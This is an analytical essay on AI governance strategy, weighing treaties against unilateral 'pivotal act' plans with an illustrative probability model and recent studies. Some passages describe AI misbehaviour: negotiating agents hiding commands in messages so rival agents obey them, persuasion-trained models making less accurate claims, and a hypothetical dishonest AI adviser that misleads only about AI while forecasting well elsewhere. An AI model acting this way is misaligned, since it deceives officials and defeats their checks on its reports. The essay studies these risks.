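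Yudkowsky (2013) had made the general argument in June, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He supposed that the future depends on a race between aligned and unaligned AI, and argued that economic growth would speed up unaligned AI more. He thought safety research depended on a long chain of insights, each building on the last, so extra people would not speed it up much, whereas ordinary AI research could use many people working in parallel and more computing power. He had several ideas for raising a country's growth but was somewhat reluctant to publish them in case they worked.

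Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away at the present pace, and a way to make it safe is 25 years away. If a reform speeds up both kinds of research by 10 percent, dangerous AI arrives in 18.2 years and the way to make it safe in 22.7, so the dangerous AI still comes first. If the reform speeds up AI research by 10 percent and safety research by only 4 percent, the gap grows from 5 years to almost 6. To reverse the order, the reform would have to speed up safety research by more than 25 percent relative to AI research, and it's hard to see why a general improvement in science would do that.

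The calculation includes only researchers. A government that could delay dangerous AI by five years would close the same gap without speeding up any research. One reader made this point in reply to Yudkowsky's argument, saying that better education and public discussion would make people more likely to handle AI well even if it arrived very suddenly. Another reader wanted AGI to arrive in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and doubted that a stagnant economy would produce such a society.

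Another critic objected that the argument required a long list of claims to all be true. The critic thought none of them deserved more than even odds, and so gave the whole argument less than a 1 percent chance of being right. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by breaking one path to it into many steps and ignoring the other paths, and that somebody could have done this to the moon landing.

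The same complaint applies to the four tests above. If general reform had an even chance of passing each one independently, it would have about a 6 percent chance of helping. But the tests aren't independent, because a government competent enough to reform itself quickly is also more likely to direct the reform at AI.

Whether improving an institution reduces AI risk seems to depend mainly on what the institution is trying to do. Some people in the field think reforms that improve an institution's aims have a clearer path to doing good than reforms that make it better at pursuing whatever aims it has. Better forecasts would help a ministry that wants to prevent an accident, but they would also help a defence department that wants to reach superintelligence before China. James Miller's two armies were not stupid, and making them smarter would not have stopped them from racing. President Trump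 has refused to slow down, so for now a more capable administration would probably push AI forward faster.

Regulators, inspectors and courts mostly use their competence to check other people, so making them more competent is safer than making laboratories or armies more competent.

### General reform against targeted help

Advocates of general reform accept much of this argument for targeted work. 80,000 Hours advises people who think one problem is clearly the most urgent to work on it directly if they can. The Effective Institutions Project, the best-known organization for improving institutions in general, reports in Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* that AI has been a core focus since 2021 and now takes most of its resources.

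The Project's other worked example supports the same conclusion. In 2019 voters in Zürich approved a proposal that roughly doubled the city's foreign aid, to about $8 million a year, and told officials to consider cost-effectiveness when spending it. The campaign cost about $220,000. The Project measured the result in years of life satisfaction, and its central estimate was 1,600 units for every $100,000 spent on the campaign. Giving the money directly to poor households would have produced about 400, and preventing malaria about 4,000. The reform succeeded and had a precise aim, yet malaria prevention, an ordinary direct programme, looked better. However, the estimate for the reform ranged from 40 to 10,000, so the reform could have been more cost-effective.

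Targeted work on AI usually means putting people who understand the technology into the bodies that make the decisions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) calls expertise and staffing inside key institutions, especially government bodies, "uncomfortably scarce", and GovAI trains people to fill the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that this can be done quickly.

| | General reform | Technical staff in AI bodies |
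|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it raises competence | Strong for short-range forecasts and payments, about 50-50 for reform projects | Strong for testing models, weaker for decisions |
| Reaches AI decisions | Only if the methods spread | Yes, from the start |
| Time to take effect | Often a decade or more | About a year in Britain |
| Main way it could speed up AI | Better science and better-run competitors | Staff who move to AI companies with what they have learned |

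The comparison makes targeted work look slightly better than it is, because more technical staff wouldn't give the British institute any legal power. A general improvement in how cabinets weigh distant dangers might help the institute more than another twenty engineers would. General reform would also help governments handle other emergencies. Someone who thinks the main AI dangers are thirty years away has good reason to prefer general reform.

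80,000 Hours adds that improving institutions and directly reducing AI risk sometimes overlap. Helping AI companies govern themselves so that they can cooperate is both a reform of decision-making and a direct way to reduce AI risk. A rule at OpenAI to stop a test if any agent is found on the open internet would have counted as both.

### AI tools as a faster route

In 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argued that AI itself could supply the missing competence. Rapid AI progress creates much of the danger, but it also makes new tools possible, and the order in which the tools arrive matters. They singled out three kinds:

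- **Tools for judgment**, such as AI forecasters and systems that check claims.
- **Tools for cooperation**, such as AI negotiators and ways of verifying an agreement.
- **Tools aimed at a particular danger**, such as AI systems that do alignment research.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought people could bring such tools forward by months or even years by collecting the right training data, devoting computing power to them, and preparing institutions to use them. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about speed better than general reform does, because a funder can choose the tools that help safety most. Small gains in time also matter more, since a verification tool that comes six months early covers half of a dangerous period that lasts one year. Douglas's case for using AI to uplift society depends on a similar idea.

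AI has shown good results in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark that gives AI models and people the same questions. In October 2025 it reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. It extrapolated that the models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI companies have released much stronger models since that report. In another study, with about a thousand participants, people who could consult an AI assistant forecast about a quarter more accurately than people who had a weaker one. An assistant told to be overconfident helped almost as much as one told to follow superforecasters' methods.

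Even when forecasts are cheap and accurate, nobody in charge has to use them, which was the obstacle the American prediction market met. AI assistants may avoid this problem because an official can consult one privately, without a new procedure or a boss's permission. Officials have adopted them quickly. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's assistant for three months and reported saving 26 minutes a day. But a study by the UK's Department for Business and Trade didn't find good evidence that the time saved made people more productive, and neither study examined whether officials made better decisions.

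For negotiation, researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that reads the opinions of a group and drafts a statement its members might all accept. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. That advantage is modest, and it was measured among citizens rather than governments with armies.

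Negotiations between AI agents look less reassuring. In a 2025 competition, contestants wrote instructions for agents that then bargained with each other in more than 100,000 rounds. Friendly agents did well, but some contestants used tricks that only work on machines, such as hiding commands in a message so that the other side's agent would obey them. Governments that let agents handle part of a treaty would have to worry about this.

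The most relevant test of AI analysis was the Hugging Face investigation, which would have covered much less without its AI readers, even though they were unreliable. AI tools may mostly help in this way over the next few years, by making it possible to look at everything, though people will still have to find the errors in the results.

### When the adviser persuades

The same ability that makes an AI adviser useful can make it misleading. In the largest study of this, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues had 19 models argue with almost 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the instructions it received made it up to 27 percent more persuasive, while making the model larger mattered less. The models persuaded mainly by filling their replies with factual claims,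 and the methods that made them most persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

So the adviser that officials find most convincing may not be the most accurate. A company that trains its product to please customers could produce such an adviser without intending to. Persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. In an earlier experiment, people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI that argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Whether the tool informs or misleads officials depends on what its makers rewarded in training, which officials usually can't see.

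The companies that sell the best AI assistants are also the ones governments are trying to regulate. A minister who asks Claude or ChatGPT whether to slow down AI is consulting an interested party's product, even if the company has done nothing to bias the answer.

Institutions can guard against bad advice as forecasting tournaments do, by scoring predictions. A ministry could ask AI assistants from several competing companies a few hundred questions whose answers will soon be known, and trust each assistant according to its record. That would catch an assistant that gives careless or flattering answers.

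A strategically dishonest AI with goals of its own could forecast elections and harvests perfectly and mislead its users only about AI, so checking its forecasts on other subjects wouldn't catch it. AI advisers are therefore least trustworthy on the question that people worried about AI most want answered, and an institution needs some competence of its own to notice when to stop relying on them.

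## When a belief about adequacy changes the best strategy

Almost everybody in these cases thinks governments are slow to see a new danger and slower to act on it. Yet they chose very different plans, and some of the most pessimistic ended up asking for a treaty. A low opinion of governments evidently doesn't determine strategy on its own, and some simple arithmetic helps show what else does.

### A model with two routes to safety

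The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI if at least one of two routes works, governance or a unilateral plan. Someone has enough money, staff and political credit to work on only one of them. The model uses three quantities:

- g is the chance that governance succeeds. It is g₁ with this person's effort and g₀ without it.
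- u is the chance that a unilateral plan succeeds, again u₁ with the effort and u₀ without it.
- d is the share of governance's chance that disappears when this person pursues the unilateral plan. If d is 0.5, trying to act alone halves the chance that governments will succeed.

Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that a project preparing to act alone frightens other laboratories and institutions long before it acts, which is why d is included.

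If the two routes are independent, both fail with probability (1 − g)(1 − u). The chance that at least one works is therefore:

- 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − u₀) for someone who chooses governance
- 1 − (1 − g₀(1 − d))(1 − u₁) for someone who chooses the unilateral plan

The table shows results for three imaginary people, with d at 0.5. The last column gives the value of u₁ that would make the two choices equal.

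| Person | g₀ to g₁ | u₀ to u₁ | Chance if they choose governance | Chance if they choose the unilateral plan | Break-even u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team-backer distrusts governments but trusts one team | 1% to 2% | 1% to 10% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| The double pessimist expects little of anyone | 4% to 6% | 0% to 1% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| The optimist thinks governments will probably cope | 50% to 55% | 2% to 10% | 55.9% | 32.5% | 41% |

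If the team-backer chooses governance, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3.0 percent. If they back the team, governance's chance of success falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.995 × 0.90), or about 10.5 percent.

### Why a pessimist can favor a treaty

The team-backer and the double pessimist both think governments have a greater than 90% chance of failing, but they should choose opposite strategies. When all the chances are small, governance is the better choice if (g₁ − g₀) + d × g₀ is greater than u₁ − u₀. The left side is what a person's effort would contribute to governance plus the harm they would do to governance by acting alone, and the right side is what their effort would contribute to the unilateral plan. The double pessimist should choose governance, because the left side is 4 percentage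 points and the right side is 1, while the team-backer should choose the unilateral plan, because the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 9.

Daniel Kokotajlo is a real example of a double pessimist. In July 2026 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They call this Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours' podcast, report that Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does happen. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He still prefers Plan A because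 he thinks every alternative is worse.

The model also helps explain MIRI's turn to governments, which its chief executive attributed to both losing hope in research and gaining hope in persuasion. If the team-backer loses only their faith in the team, so that u₀ falls to 0 and u₁ to 1 percent, governance wins narrowly, by 2.0 percent to 1.5. If they instead keep that faith and adopt the double pessimist's higher hopes for governance, the unilateral plan still wins, by 11.8 percent to 6.9. So the loss of faith matters more, at least with these numbers. But if the team-backer lost faith in the team and also believed that nobody in government would listen, so that effort added nothing to g, the unilateral plan would stay slightly ahead, by 1.5 percent to 1.0. This fits the order of events at MIRI, which began to campaign only once people had started listening.

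### What it costs to try acting alone

The optimist's choice depends mostly on d. If acting alone did no damage to cooperation (d = 0), the two options would be nearly equal, at 55.9 percent for governance and 55.0 percent for the unilateral plan. Each 0.1 increase in d lowers the unilateral plan's chance by 4.5 points. The team-backer can almost ignore d, because raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the unilateral plan's chance only from 10.9 percent to 10.0 percent.

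This may explain why the argument over pivotal acts made little progress. Evidence about how frightened other laboratories would be could change an optimist's view a lot, but it would hardly change a team-backer's.

The value of d can also be negative. Anthropic claims that a careful company makes good rules more likely by showing competitors and legislators that precautions are practical. If the optimist thought a lone company's example would make governance a fifth more likely to succeed, the unilateral plan would come out ahead, 64 percent to 55.9 percent. Critch and Amodei can therefore have similar opinions of governments but disagree about whether a laboratory that goes first frightens the others or shows them that precautions are practical.

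A natural response to this uncertainty is to put some effort into both governance and unilateral strategies. The essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans with several independent ways to succeed over plans in which every condition has to hold. Its example of the latter is Google's safety plan of April 2025, which depends on at least eight conditions. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 percent of the time.

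That is good advice when the plans don't interfere with each other, but a unilateral plan that alarms everyone else can do harm even if it takes no extra resources. Suppose the optimist could pursue both routes at full strength. With d at 0.5, the combined chance would be 34.8 percent, far below the 55.9 percent for governance alone. The double pessimist's chance would also fall, from 6.0 percent to 4.0 percent. Only the team-backer's would rise, by less than half a percentage point.

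Most people probably aren't sure which of the three descriptions fits the world. Acting on the team-backer's view in the optimist's world lowers the chance of survival by 23.4 percentage points, while the opposite mistake lowers it by 7.5. Governance is therefore the better bet unless a person is more than about 76 percent sure that the team-backer is right. This result depends heavily on d. If acting alone did no damage, the unilateral plan would be the better bet for anyone less than 90 percent sure that the optimist is right.

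### Where the model breaks

The model's weakest part is its inputs. Nobody has a way to tell a 1 percent chance that governments will succeed from a 4 percent chance, and for a pessimist that difference can change which strategy is best. The model is more useful for finding out which belief two people disagree about than for deciding what either of them should do.

The calculation also treats the two routes as independent, which they aren't. If alignment turns out to be easy, a small team may solve it and a modest law may also be enough, so the two routes tend to succeed in the same circumstances. For the optimist, with no damage to cooperation, governance wins by 55 percent to 50 if the routes overlap as much as possible, and the unilateral plan wins by 60 percent to 57 if they never succeed together. People who defend unilateral plans usually have the second case in mind, in which the team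 succeeds only where governments fail.

Strategies can also interfere with each other in less obvious ways. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that ordinary safety work may make a ban on advanced AI less likely, because it prevents the small accidents that would alarm the public. If so, even a cautious company that threatens nobody hinders one kind of governance. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let accidents happen for the sake of a ban that may never come. They add that an accident small enough to survive might look like a glitch that engineers can fix. The argument doesn't make preventing accidents a mistake, but it means that g for a treaty and g for routine regulation can move in opposite directions.

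A team also comes from the society it distrusts and may share its inadequacy, which was the difficulty with the 2017 plan. The team-backer thinks one project is five times as likely to succeed as all the world's governments, even after the backer has put every effort into helping the governments. But suppose the project has a 10 percent chance of success only if it is operationally adequate, and there is a one in five chance that it is. Then u₁ is 2 percent, below the team-backer's break-even point of 2.5 percent, and governance becomes the better choice.

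Finally, the model assumes that governance can continue after a unilateral attempt fails, but a failed attempt might kill everybody. If f is the chance of that, the unilateral plan's chance of success becomes u₁ + (1 − u₁ − f) × g₀(1 − d). With f at 30 percent, the optimist's figure drops from 32.5 percent to 25.0, but the team-backer's drops only from 10.5 percent to 10.3. Someone who already expects everybody to die sees almost nothing to lose in a gamble that might kill them sooner, which is how Yudkowsky could accept such bad odds in *AGI Ruin*. People who don't share that expectation would bear the risk too.

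The order of events matters as well. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three broad strategies that governments could follow:

- **Cooperative development.** National and international rules favor trustworthy developers, whose AI systems then help defend against dangerous ones.
- **Strategic advantage.** The United States or an alliance takes over its AI companies and races to a dominant position.
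- **Global moratorium.** States jointly slow or stop the most advanced work.

A country that starts with cooperative development can switch to either of the other strategies if things go badly, but once it starts racing, it will find it much harder to return to cooperation because its rivals now distrust it. This is an argument for trying governance first when people expect to learn more within a few years, even if their best guess today slightly favors the unilateral plan. The argument weakens as the time left to switch runs out.

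### Whether beliefs about AI matter more

When Raymond Arnold asked in 2022 whether beliefs about civilization were a crux, Rohin Shah answered that disagreements about how intelligence works seemed far more important. Changing his mind about adequacy would change his estimate of the danger "some amount". He was mainly unsure how strong human oversight must be during training for an AI to do what its overseers intend. He thought disaster depended on whether the people training powerful systems had oversight that strong, and that this was mainly a matter of technical progress, though adequacy affected it too.

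*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* seems to support him. It varies only two things, how hard alignment is and how long the world has before AI can do any remote worker's job, and its preferred strategy changes several times:

- If that is more than about twenty years away, it prefers cooperative development however hard alignment is.
- If alignment is fairly easy but less than five years remain, it leans towards strategic advantage.
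- If alignment is very hard and time is short, only a moratorium makes sense, since it no longer matters who wins the race.

The paper's conclusion that hard alignment favors a moratorium assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them, which sets adequacy aside. When the paper ranks the strategies by how easily advocates could get governments to adopt them, cooperative development comes first and the moratorium last. Hard alignment therefore calls for the policy that governments are least likely to adopt, and whether that policy is worth advocating depends on beliefs about adequacy.

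The earlier cases mostly support Shah, because in each one a belief about the engineering shaped the strategy at least as much as a belief about governments did. Wei Dai was as pessimistic about elites as Yudkowsky was in 2013, but Dai rejected the plan to build a Friendly AI because he thought the philosophy was too hard for a small team. Covid lowered Christiano's opinion of institutions, but he still opposed pivotal acts, partly because he expected AI to improve gradually. MIRI gave up on its own technical plan before it took up an international halt.

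Anthropic is the clearest exception. When the company withdrew its promise to pause even if others didn't, it blamed competitors and the lack of effective rules, and didn't claim to have learned that AI was safer.

The dispute over Plan A involves both kinds of belief. thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Soares, who thinks that people who use AI to work on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He would rather shut the research down, which the scenario calls Plan S. Kokotajlo thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at high speed might solve alignment in a few years. Their disagreement is about engineering. Plan A is sympathetic to Plan S but does not recommend it, mainly because it expects a shutdown agreement to be unstable, which is a judgment about governments.

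People outside this circle who reject Plan A usually do so for a simpler reason. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observes that critics who call the plan naive about international cooperation mostly don't expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who shares that view has no reason to accept the burdens of a treaty, however competent governments are.

Shah seems right about which belief to examine first, but the two beliefs are hard to separate. Expecting small accidents before large ones raises g even if one's opinion of civil servants stays the same, as Yudkowsky's 2013 remark about gradually larger disasters showed. When someone says governments will fail at AI, it's worth asking whether they would say the same about a danger that gave ten years' warning.

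### Whether the strategy shapes the belief

So far we have assumed that beliefs about adequacy shape the choice of strategy, but people probably sometimes choose a strategy first and then come to believe what justifies it.

The simplest cause is money. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in shares, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so these evaluators could lose a great deal by raising the alarm. The paper proposes paying them in cash, which would remove their largest conflict of interest, though they would still want to keep their well-paid jobs. Owning shares also gives staff, like their companies, a motive to doubt regulators.

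Other groups have weaker versions of this problem. A policy institute can raise money more easily if its donors think governments will listen, and a research group can if its donors think only research will help. We can judge how much self-interest has shaped a group's belief partly by whether the group has ever changed that belief against its own interest. MIRI did when it announced that its main research program had largely failed. That doesn't make its current view of governments correct, but it makes self-interest a poor explanation for that view.

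Pessimism about governance can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose governance has a 5 percent chance of success if only a few worried people work on it and a 40 percent chance if most of them do, while acting alone has a 10 percent chance. Someone who expects the others to give up on governance will act alone, since 10 percent is better than 5. If everyone reasons this way, governance has only a 5 percent chance. If everyone instead expected the others to keep working on governance, they would all do so, and its chance would be 40 percent. Either choice is reasonable given what each person expects of the others. Buyers and sellers similarly stay on an inferior classified-ads site because each expects the others to stay.

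thezvi makes a short version of this argument. To the objections that America would never agree to Plan A and that China would never agree to it, he gives the same answer, "Not with that attitude." It is a reasonable thing to tell someone who is deciding whether to try, but it doesn't show that the objection is wrong.

The effect is also limited to institutions that worried outsiders can influence. A few hundred more people working on AI policy in London or Washington might well change what a ministry there knows, as the British institute's quick start suggests. They would have much less effect on the Chinese leadership, and pessimism about Beijing could be correct no matter how many people shared it. Past efforts leave it unclear how strong the effect is, since MIRI's public campaign went better than MIRI expected and the attempt to win a ban on gain-of-function research after Covid went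 worse.

Optimism can do similar harm. If everyone assumes a treaty is coming, nobody will prepare for going without one, and a forecast inflated to encourage people will mislead the planners who rely on it. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, avoids this problem by describing Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction and stating separately that the plan probably won't happen.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

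An adviser can prepare a plan for each level of political will and use whichever fits when the time comes, without relying on a single forecast of how governments will behave. *AI 2040* describes four alternatives to Plan A, and thezvi summarizes all five plans. The table sorts them by how much they would require of governments, an order inferred from his descriptions.

| Plan | What happens | What governments would have to do |
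|---|---|---|
| D, race | Companies build superintelligence as fast as they can | Nothing |
| C, burn the lead | The leader spends its advantage on safety | Little, if the leading company is willing |
| B, fight China | The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time | One government must accept a serious conflict |
| A, coordinated slowdown | The United States and China limit AI together and inspect each other's data centers | Two rivals must agree and keep their word for at least a decade |
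| S, shut it all down | Work toward superintelligence stops | Many governments must give up much of the benefit, perhaps for longer |

A very low opinion of governments leads to Plans C and D, while Plan B suits someone who expects determination from one government but no trust between two. The plans aren't ordered by how much competence they require from governments. Plan S, like MIRI's halt, may require less than a plan such as A, in which officials would have to keep raising the limit on AI at a safe speed.

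Sorting plans this way can lead a team that expects little from governments to prepare mainly for an international agreement. Suppose a team thinks there is a 70 percent chance that governments will do almost nothing, a 20 percent chance that one will act alone, and a 10 percent chance that the United States and China will agree. Suppose also that its preparation would raise the chance of survival by 1 percentage point in the first situation, 3 in the second and 15 in the third. The expected gains are 0.7, 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points, so the team should spend most of its time preparing for the agreement, even though it thinks that outcome is the least likely.

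A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* calls this "playing to our outs", a phrase from card games for playing as though the card you need will come up. Alexander makes a similar argument in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), citing Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Several people who discussed Plan A mentioned Covid, when governments paid for lockdowns that few people would have thought possible in January 2020.

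The calculation depends on preparation being worth much more when governments are willing. If a president who wanted a deal would get a good one without help, the 15 points might instead be close to zero. A plan for unusually willing governments also has to work when they are only fairly willing. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen but that worse versions of it would still help, since inspection and openness about research provide much of the benefit.

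A willing government also has to stay willing. Alexander explains that the scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat" but tries to portray China and other countries realistically. Even so, the scenario casts doubt on whether a deal would last. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia survived a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. If a deal had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty.

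For people who already favor a treaty, the important belief about adequacy is how long governments would keep one. Arnold, who asked the general questions in 2022, now thinks this matters for choosing between Plan A and Plan S. Someone who expects a deal to last ten years should want researchers to use the time quickly, with help from AI, while someone who expects fifty can wait for safer methods. Hidden chips also limit how long a deal could last. By the scenario's estimate, inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

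Buterin suggests a way for people with opposite beliefs to agree on a plan now. They would list events that would show AI had become dangerous, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent, and promise to seriously consider a slowdown if enough of them happened by a certain date. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept because they expect never to have to keep the promise, and worried people could accept because they expect the events to happen. thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since people have often ignored warning signs they once called red lines. Anthropic's promise to pause was a similar commitment, made unilaterally, and it lasted less than two and a half years. A law would be harder to abandon, but a legislature would have to pass it before the events happened.
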